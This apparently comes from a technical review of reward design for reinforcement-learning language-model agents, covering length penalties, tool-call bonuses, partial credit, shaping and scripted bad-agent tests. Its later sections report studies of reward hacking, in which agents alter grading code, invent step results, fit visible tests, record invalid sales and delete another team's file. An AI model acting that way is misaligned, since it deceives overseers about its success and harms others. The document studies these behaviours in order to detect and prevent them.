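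The same arithmetic applies to agents that use tools. An agent that fails after twenty pointless searches has written more text than one that gives up after a single search, so dividing by length gives each of its tokens a smaller penalty. Training can therefore under-penalize long failures even if the reward doesn't depend on tool calls.

### Rewarding longer reasoning

After DeepSeek-R1, some researchers tried to get better reasoning by paying for length directly. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, tested this on agents that choose tools and fill in their arguments. Their standard reward gave up to 1 point for format and between −3 and 3 points for matching the reference calls. To this they added

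$$R_{\text{length}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{reasoning tokens}}{512},\ 1\right)$$

The untrained models rarely wrote more than half of the 512-token target. In a second version, the target grew steadily during training to 1,024 tokens. The table gives overall accuracy on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a tool-use benchmark.

| Model | No length reward | Fixed target | Growing target |
|---|---|---|---|
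| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.20% | 33.23% | 28.51% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.98% | 48.89% | 48.24% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.10% | 44.98% | 43.15% |

The reward made the models reason at greater length, especially the Qwen models, which were the ones that lost accuracy. The largest drop was in how often the smallest model recognised that none of the available tools was suitable, from 56.44% of cases without the length reward to 4.52% with the fixed target. Qian and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to overthinking.

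As with a small bonus per tool call, GRPO may have magnified the length reward in groups where every run matched the reference calls perfectly.

*R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reports the same result outside tool use. When a model that answers questions about images was rewarded for length, its responses became much longer, but its accuracy stayed about the same.

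### Length and accuracy on the same question

Length may still help indicate whether a response is correct when long responses were not rewarded. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's responses to 500 maths problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% in a medium-length group and was 44.4% in the longest group. Qwen3-30B-Thinking's accuracy was still 84.4% in its longest group, only a few points below its peak. These figures pool all the problems, so difficulty explains some of DeepSeek-R1's decline, as it did with tool calls.

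Sampling the same question many times removes question difficulty as a confounder. *Re²* (2026) drew 128 responses per problem and found that long ones typically began with a mistake, such as choosing the wrong approach, and seldom recovered however much more the model wrote. Here the error causes the length, so cutting the response short wouldn't correct it.

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared each response's length with the typical length of a right answer to the same question. Accuracy was high at almost any length on easy questions and low at every length on the hardest. On questions in between, which the models sometimes solved, accuracy peaked at or slightly below the average length of a right answer and fell as responses got shorter or longer than that.

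*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) compared pairs of responses from the same model that followed the same plan, with one response at least 1.5 times as long as the other. Language models checked that the plans matched. In one Qwen model's raw samples, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.252, but the relationship nearly vanished once the plan was fixed. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer response was right 0.5 percentage points less often (95% confidence interval, 1.0 to 0.0 points lower). Across five models derived from DeepSeek-R1, it was right 1.9 points more often.

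The content of the extra text mattered more. In the models that gained from longer responses, the extra text more often included checks, such as substituting the answer back into the problem, when the longer response won. Restating or elaborating a point made no difference. This is good evidence against rewarding token count by itself. It doesn't show that all extra reasoning is useless, because comparing only responses with the same plan excludes those that became long by abandoning a bad plan for a better one.

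### What length penalties do to hard questions

Long reasoning costs money, so developers often penalise it. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a standard form, in which a wrong answer earns 0 and a right one earns

$$R = 1 - \gamma \times \text{length}$$

A length penalty, like a flat penalty on tool calls, can remove the incentive to work through a hard question. *PACE* (2026) shows that if a question needs *L* tokens of reasoning, the per-token penalty γ must be smaller than 1/*L*. Otherwise, a right answer earns no more than an immediate wrong one.

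On the 3,000 problems in *The Halt Vector* (2026), right answers took about 2,342 tokens on easy problems and 7,365 on hard ones. With γ = 0.0002, a typical right answer earns 0.53 on an easy problem and −0.47 on a hard one. The typical right answer to a hard problem earns a positive reward only if γ is below about 0.00014. The easy answer then keeps at least 68% of its reward, so there is less pressure to shorten it.

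*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) shows the damage in a small Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Every response, right or wrong, lost 0.005 per token, so a right answer of 200 tokens earned nothing. Here are the results after 50 training steps:

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 97.8% | 83.9% | 41.3 | 17.7 |
| SVAMP | 64.3% | 54.3% | 40.1 | 16.6 |
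| GSM8K | 53.9% | 35.6% | 78.4 | 29.4 |
| GSM-Hard | 15.3% | 8.1% | 97.3 | 39.5 |

The model lost 14% of its right answers on MultiArith, the easiest test, and 47% on GSM-Hard. Its average reward on GSM8K still rose from about 0.15 to 0.21, because the length penalty fell by more than the reward for accuracy did.

Several methods relax the length penalty on hard questions. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) penalizes only responses that come close to the maximum length, and multiplies the penalty on a correct answer by $s^\gamma$, where *s* is the share of attempts that succeed and γ is here an exponent. If γ = 1 and two of eight attempts succeed, a correct answer receives a quarter of the full penalty. Responses that hit the limit without finishing always receive the full penalty. *Balancing the Reasoning Load* (2026) shortens reasoning on easy problems and lengthens it on hard ones, and reports higher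 accuracy than ordinary GRPO.

It's less clear that adjusting for difficulty is always worthwhile. In an analysis of stored responses, *The Halt Vector* found that a single length budget left about 52% of problems without a useful training signal, compared with 1% when each problem had its own budget. In training, however, the penalty with a single budget beat every version with separate budgets, though it shortened reasoning by only 5.9%, and accuracy fell from 81.3% to 80.3%.

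### Scoring, controlling, capping or ignoring length

Length belongs in the score when the user specifies a length. If the task is to write an abstract with a 100-word limit, a program can check the word count, and the reward for length should depend only on whether the abstract meets the limit. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that many requests don't state the expected length, and that stating it removes the ambiguity that length-controlled scores try to correct afterwards.

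When a judge compares answers to open-ended requests, the designer should control for length and publish both the adjusted and unadjusted scores. The direction of length bias now depends on the judge, so it's worth testing the judge first by padding the better answer in some pairs and the worse one in others. A correction designed for GPT-3.5 Turbo could increase the bias of a judge that already scores padded answers lower.

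If a program can check the final answer, the safest default is to leave reasoning length out of the reward and cap it to control costs. To check whether the cap is too low, a designer can let a sample of the cut-off runs continue and count how many reach the correct answer. If shorter reasoning is a goal, the length penalty should apply mainly to correct answers on questions the agent usually solves, where shortening is least likely to reduce accuracy.

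Logging average response length separately for right and wrong runs is also useful. If only the wrong runs are getting longer, the division by length in the training code is one of the first things to check. With a model like DeepSeek-R1, an unusually long response may mean the model made a mistake early on, and starting again may work better than letting it continue.

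## Choosing and testing a score

Length, tool calls and page counts can all rise without the agent doing better work. A designer can avoid much of this trouble by choosing the score in the following order:

1. If a program can check the result, reward only the result.
2. If the agent succeeds too rarely to learn from that, give partial credit for the answer, and then for evidence found.
3. If a count has to stay in the reward, limit what each extra unit can earn.
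4. Before training, score some deliberately bad agents and check that honest runs beat them.
5. During training, log the counts without rewarding them, and have people review a sample of runs.

### Rewarding only the result

Zhao and colleagues used an all-or-nothing reward for customer-service agents that talk to a simulated user and look up or change records in a database. They also argue that rewarding these agents for formatting correctly, choosing the right tool or making calls that run without errors may discourage trial and error.

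The researchers first trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate about 2,000 example runs, then applied reinforcement learning with the all-or-nothing reward. The table gives percentage scores on several tests of agents that use tools.

| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, retail | 47.6 | 58.9 | 72.6 |
| τ-bench, airline | 18.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 |
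| τ²-bench, telecom | 24.8 | 19.3 | 28.3 |
| BFCL Multi-Turn | 19.6 | 26.0 | 28.4 |
| ACEBench Agent | 72.5 | 76.6 | 82.5 |

The reinforcement learning used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. According to *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), the benchmark's retail test set also has 115 tasks, so the retail score probably comes from tasks the agent trained on. The last three rows are better evidence, and in them reinforcement learning added 2.4 to 9.0 points to the scores from imitation.

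These results show that the reward can work, but not that it works better than the alternatives, because Zhao and colleagues didn't train a version with partial credit. Imitation may also have made success common enough for the reward to be useful. Without imitation, reinforcement learning left the BFCL score at 19.3, about where it started.

Zhao and colleagues also relaxed the check. τ-bench normally requires the agent to tell the user certain facts, such as how many items are in stock. They found that this requirement interfered with learning to use the tools, so they dropped it. An agent could then update the database correctly, tell the customer something false, and still earn the full reward.

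### Partial credit for the answer

An all-or-nothing reward is less useful for an agent that is nearly always wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* compared three rewards on a 0.8-billion-parameter model. The first gave 1 for an exact match with the reference answer, the second gave the word-overlap score F1, and the third gave F1, except that wrong answers in the proper format received 0.1. The researchers trained three agents with each reward and measured exact matches on seven question-answering benchmarks, taking each agent's best result from the first 180 training steps. The untrained model scored 9.2%.

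| Reward | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 30.1% | 26.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% |
| F1 | 31.3% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 30.5% |
| F1 with a minimum of 0.1 | 32.2% | 29.2% | 30.8% | 30.7% |

The exact-match reward came last all three times, even though the test measured exact matches. If the rewards were equally good, exact match would come last all three times with a probability of one in 27, and the chance of any one reward coming last every time would be one in nine. Two of the three sets of agents trained for longer, and in one of them the exact-match agent then overtook one of the others. So this is moderate evidence for partial credit in very small models, and weak evidence about large ones.

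The agents trained on exact matches mainly had trouble finishing. On questions that combine several facts, 22.8% of their runs ended without an answer, compared with 12.7% for agents trained on F1 and 5.0% for those trained on F1 with the minimum. Among finished runs with two searches, the exact-match agents were right slightly more often than the others. An exact-match reward is 0 for both a wrong answer and no answer, so an agent that is usually wrong gains little by finishing.

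An agent can also exploit partial credit. Suppose it assigns equal probability to the Würm, the Neckar and the Nagold being the river in the Kepler question. If it names one, its expected F1 is 0.33. If it answers "Würm Neckar Nagold", it gives the correct word and two extra, for an F1 of 0.5. The agent therefore earns a higher expected F1 reward by listing every candidate, while the list earns nothing under an exact-match reward.

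The 0.1 minimum also makes training curves misleading. In one set of agents, the version with the minimum reached the highest training reward, 0.358, but its share of exact matches in training peaked at 20.5%. The exact-match version's reward peaked at 0.216, but its share of exact matches was slightly higher, at 21.6%. A designer comparing rewards should use the same measure for all of them.

### Rewarding evidence instead of activity

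If the agent needs feedback before it reaches an answer, the designer can reward what its searches find. Hao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *DynaSearcher*, use training questions that come with a list of supporting documents and the number of steps needed. On top of the reward for the answer, a run earns

$$R_{\text{evidence}} = 0.5\,(\text{recall} - p), \qquad p = \max\big(-0.2,\ 1 - 0.9^{\,t-i}\big)$$

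where recall is the share of the supporting documents the agent retrieved, *t* is the number of searches and *i* is the number of steps needed. Finding the same document twice doesn't raise recall, but an agent could still search endlessly in the hope of finding more. Hao and colleagues added the penalty *p* to prevent this form of reward hacking.

On a question with two documents and two steps, an agent that finds both documents scores 0.50 if it uses two searches, 0.41 if it uses four and 0.22 if it uses ten. The first extra search lowers the score by 0.05, and finding a missing document adds 0.25, so that search raises the expected score if it has more than a 20% chance of finding one. Each further search lowers the score by 10% less than the one before, so the penalty per extra search is smallest for the agents that search most.

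Adding these rewards raised average F1 from 53.9 to 58.9 on datasets used in training, and from 34.3 to 38.8 on others. But the share of answers that contained the reference answer rose much less, from 57.1% to 59.2% and from 33.6% to 34.0%. Some of the F1 gain may therefore come from more concise answers. The recall reward and the penalty were added at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

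Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, compare three ways to measure the evidence a search agent has found. They split each training question into subquestions and record which passages answer each one.

- Coverage is the share of subquestions whose passages the agent has retrieved.
- Coverage with dependencies counts a subquestion only once the agent has also found the evidence for the subquestions it depends on.
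- Answer match is 1 once any retrieved document contains the final answer, and 0 before that.

Only progress beyond the previous best earns credit. If $\phi_t$ is the measure after search *t*, with $\phi_0 = 0$, the search earns

$$e_t = \max\Big(0,\ \phi_t - \max_{u<t}\phi_u\Big)$$

Here is an invented run on the Kepler question, in which the agent starts with a broad search and then follows a hunch:

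| Search | What it finds | Coverage | Coverage with dependencies | Answer match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers of Baden-Württemberg | A list that includes the Würm | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weil der Stadt river | The town lies on the Würm | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Johannes Kepler birthplace | Kepler came from Weil der Stadt | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Johannes Kepler birthplace | The same page | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Answer match is the easiest of the three to game, because an agent can earn full credit by listing many rivers without identifying the right one. Coverage is harder to game, but it needs annotated passages, and an agent that finds the same fact on an unannotated page earns no credit.

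Huang and colleagues used this credit in two ways. The first added a quarter of a run's total credit to its reward, the F1 of the answer. The second kept the reward unchanged and adjusted the advantage of each search query, depending on how its credit compared with that of other runs' searches at the same step. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model each way and tested it on 3,197 questions. When trained with F1 as the only reward, the model had an average F1 of 51.25.

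| Measure of evidence | Added to the run's reward | Credited to each search |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 52.64 | 54.34 |
| Coverage with dependencies | 52.82 | 52.96 |
| Answer match | 52.66 | 53.51 |

Crediting the search that found the evidence seems to matter. Shuffling the credits among runs lowered average F1 from 54.34 to 52.22 for coverage and from 53.51 to 50.39 for answer match, which was worse than training on the answer alone.

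On a separate set of 1,200 annotated questions, crediting each search for coverage raised the average share of evidence found from 27.5% to 32.0%, while searches per question rose only from 2.45 to 2.55. But at a given level of coverage, the agent trained this way answered about as well as the one trained on F1 alone, so there was little sign that it had learned to use evidence better. One way to test this would be to alter the retrieved text, as described earlier.

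### Limiting a count

A designer who has no annotations may still want to encourage an agent to use a tool. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and each call earns 0.05. A run that makes 30 calls and ends in a wrong answer then earns 1.50, more than the 1.20 earned by a run that makes four calls and ends in a right answer. A wrong run earns more than a right one whenever it makes over 20 more calls.

The designer can pay the bonus only to right answers (a gated bonus), pay it only once however many calls the agent makes (a capped bonus), or do both:

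| Run | Calls | Additive | Gated | Capped | Gated and capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 30 | 1.50 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Right, from memory | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Right | 4 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Right, with padding | 30 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

The gate keeps the rewards of incorrect runs below those of correct ones, but a correct run can still more than double its reward by adding 26 pointless calls. The cap solves both problems because an incorrect run can earn at most 0.05 and calls after the first add nothing.

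A capped bonus still gives the agent an incentive to make one unnecessary call, and GRPO can magnify that incentive even when the bonus is gated, as in the earlier example of four right answers. A capped bonus therefore suits tasks that nearly always need the tool, and the designer can drop it once the agent uses the tool reliably, as R1-Searcher's developers did after the first training stage. On mixed tasks, a judge can decide which calls were needed. This takes more resources but avoids rewarding a search on a question the agent could answer from memory.

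### A bonus the agent pays back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses can guide an agent without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that gives every state a value. Moving from state *s* to state *s′* then earns an extra

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. For a page bonus, let Φ be 0.05 times the number of pages opened so far, and 0 once the run has ended. Without discounting (γ = 1), the agent earns 0.05 each time it opens a page and pays everything back when it answers. In run A on the Kepler question, the two pages earn 0.05 each and the answer costs 0.10. The bonuses over a whole run always cancel:

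$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0) = 0$$

An agent that opens 40 pages gains 2.00 along the way and loses 2.00 at the end, so looping earns it nothing extra. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task. An ordinary page bonus carries this risk because the agent keeps it.

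Potential-based shaping can help only if the training method gives credit to individual steps. Standard GRPO uses only a run's total reward, and the shaping bonus adds zero to every total, so training goes exactly as it would without the bonus. A method that credits individual steps gets a signal as soon as the agent opens a page, which can speed up learning if opening pages actually helps the agent reach the answer.

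Huang and colleagues' coverage measure also works as a potential, but they don't subtract the coverage credit at the end of a run. A run keeps up to 0.25, so one with an F1 of 0.5 and full coverage outranks one with an F1 of 0.7 and no coverage. If the credit were subtracted, it would have no effect on the run's total. The version that raised F1 from 51.25 to 52.64 therefore provides a signal that GRPO can use, but loses the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

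### Trying bad agents first

A designer can find many of these problems before training by writing simple scripts that behave badly and scoring them. Useful scripts include one that does nothing, one that repeats a call, and one that completes the task and then adds unnecessary steps. If any of them scores as well as an honest run, the model may learn the same strategy during training.

The table shows three of the rewards above on a question like the Kepler one, with two facts to find. The repeating agent finds only the birthplace. The last column applies Hao and colleagues' formulas literally, including the 0.1 they give for a wrong answer in the right format.

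| Run | Searches | Answer + 0.05 per search | Answer + 0.25 × coverage | Hao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Repeats one search, wrong | 30 | 1.50 | 0.13 | −0.12 |
| Honest, finds nothing, wrong | 3 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Honest, right | 4 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.41 |
| Right, with padding | 30 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.03 |

The count fails because the repeating agent and the padding agent both score higher than the honest one. The coverage reward neither encourages nor discourages padding. Hao and colleagues' reward discourages padding, but it gives a small bonus for using fewer searches than expected, so an agent that does nothing scores higher than one that makes three honest searches and finds nothing. This could teach an agent to give up on hard questions. Their agent's good results suggest that it didn't do this often, but a script could have revealed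 the problem in minutes, and giving the bonus only for right answers would fix it.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports that an agent that returns immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks in the τ-bench benchmark. In one airline task, a customer asks for a refund on a ticket that may not be refundable. The agent should look up the booking and refuse if the ticket isn't refundable. The check only compares the final database with the correct one, so when no refund is due, an agent that never looks at the booking also passes.

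Zhao and colleagues' model improved from 18.5% to 46.5% on the airline tasks, but the do-nothing agent scores 38%. Part of the improvement may have come from learning to leave the database unchanged, which is often correct in these tasks and earns the same score whether or not the agent checked the booking. Dropping the requirement to tell the user certain facts can only have increased the number of tasks that the do-nothing agent passes.

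*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* tested τ-bench's scorer without running a model. The researchers took a saved run that had passed and changed one database entry to a wrong value, leaving its format intact. The score correctly dropped from 1 to 0, and did so again when they changed a required answer. But an empty run still passed 5 of the 115 retail tasks. A designer can also reword a right answer, for example from "Würm" to "the River Würm", to check that it still passes.

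Even a scorer for open-ended work can reward an empty submission. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a task to summarise a book chapter, in which the agent read the chapter and stopped without writing anything. The scorer gave it full marks.

Saved runs can also help a designer choose the size of a bonus. Before training with the evidence bonus added to the run's reward, Huang and colleagues applied different bonus sizes to 3,840 saved runs. They counted how often the bonus ranked a run with a lower F1 above a run with a higher F1 on the same question.

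| Maximum bonus | Reversed pairs, coverage with dependencies | Reversed pairs, answer match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.19% | 0.38% |
| 0.25 | 0.57% | 1.49% |
| 1.00 | 1.99% | 3.90% |

They chose 0.25, which also guarantees that a fully correct answer beats one with an F1 of 0. But the saved runs came from agents that had not trained on this version of the bonus, so the test can't show how an agent would behave after learning to exploit it. Testing scripted bad agents partly addresses this, and a χ² penalty can keep the trained policy closer to the runs the designer has examined.

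### Checking runs during training

During training, the designer can log tool calls, pages visited and length without rewarding them. Zhao and colleagues found that the number of turns per run rose early in training and then settled at about 21 to 23, while response length hardly changed. Calls to three general tools fell: a calculator, a tool for writing down thoughts, and one for handing the customer over to a person. The reward did not penalise these calls, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent stopped using tools that contributed little.

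A logged count still needs interpretation. In the study of small search agents, one agent trained on F1 went from 6.6 tool calls per question to 3.4 as its accuracy rose. But in seven of the nine training runs, saved versions of the agent that made more calls also tended to be more accurate. The researchers think calls fell because long attempts hit the limit of 8,192 tokens before the agent could answer. In every training run, the share of attempts that hit the limit had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the share that had no valid answer. A designer who sees calls fall as accuracy rises should check the token limit before concluding that less searching is better.

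Designers can't tell from the logs whether the score still tracks true success, so people need to read some of the runs. A random sample can easily miss rare behaviour, like the loops in the page-count example, but the logged counts can help people choose which runs to read. Suppose 1% of runs contain loops, all of them among the 5% of runs with the most calls. One in five runs in that group then contains a loop, and a random sample of 20 from the group has a 99% chance of including at least one. The designer still needs a random sample of all runs to estimate the overall success rate, and both samples should include runs that passed and runs that failed.

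A second model can read far more runs than people can, but it needs checking too. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to look for cheating in whole runs, including the agent's reasoning. Its researchers revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much cheating it missed by testing it on cases that people had identified. They treat the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds.

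### Result checks are proxies too

An agent can also game a check of the final result. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models tasks such as cleaning data, analysing logs and speeding up programs. Each task had an honest solution, but the working environment also offered shortcuts, as many real test environments do. A program looked for six kinds of shortcut in the logs:

- using answers or other information that was not meant to be part of the task
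- changing the code or settings that measure success
- skipping required steps or inventing their results
- satisfying a shallow format check without doing the work
- tailoring a solution to the visible tests
- disrupting the grading

Across the 13 models, the share of runs with a shortcut ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The most common kind of shortcut was skipping or inventing steps, at 31% of cases. A high success rate did not mean few shortcuts, since OpenAI's o3 had both the second-highest success rate, 87.9%, and the second-highest rate of shortcuts, 11.8%.

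DeepSeek-V3, which shares its architecture and pretraining with R1-Zero but had much less reinforcement learning, took shortcuts in only 0.6% of runs. The two models' later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the difference.

Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found three false alarms, and found no missed shortcuts in 50 unflagged runs. With a sample that small, up to 7% of unflagged runs could contain missed shortcuts (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), so some of the low rates may be underestimates.

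Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested models in eight settings, five of which involve no coding. Some settings contain a simple count. In one, a sales agent is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a program checks that the agent submitted a correctly formatted answer for every task, but the instructions for one task are missing, and some agents invent an answer. Other settings let the agent ask only friendly customers for a rating, or hide an email that recommends a rival assistant.

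Every leading model tested gamed its instructions at least occasionally in most of the settings. The researchers also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model gamed its instructions more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Telling models not to use the specific shortcut didn't eliminate the behaviour, but it reduced the rate for all but one model, whose rate was already low. This method also requires the designer to know about the shortcut in advance.

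Newer models still cheat at very different rates. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages each model's share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, which would have looked like success if measured by the amount of space freed.

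The rates from these three evaluations aren't comparable, because the tasks and the definitions of cheating differ. But models differed on the same tasks, which shows that a check can look reliable with one agent and fail with another. A designer should therefore repeat the tests when the model changes.

Designers can also make the checks harder to game. Thaman compared the ordinary environment with one that had stricter checks, verified each step, varied the intermediate results and limited which files the agent could read. Shortcuts fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, while the success rate barely changed (83.2% and 82.8%). On their own, stricter checks and protected grading files cut shortcuts most, by 41.5%, followed by limited file access at 36.9%. Agents can also exploit a test that stays the same. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* describes an agent that had to write a program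 to fight other programs in a simulated computer. Each opponent stayed the same for 100 rounds and the program's memory carried over, so the agent wrote a program that tried two prepared strategies and then kept using whichever won more. The researchers recommend varying the opponents and clearing the memory between rounds.

Task difficulty also affects how often agents game a check. Thaman made the tasks harder without adding any new shortcuts, and the rate rose for all 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8% and DeepSeek-R1-Zero from 13.9% to 22.3%. The increase for Sonnet alone could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a rise in every model. Honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls on the harder tasks and 12 on the standard ones, so the shortcuts saved more work. A designer who tests a check only on easy tasks may therefore underestimate how often agents will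 game it on hard ones.
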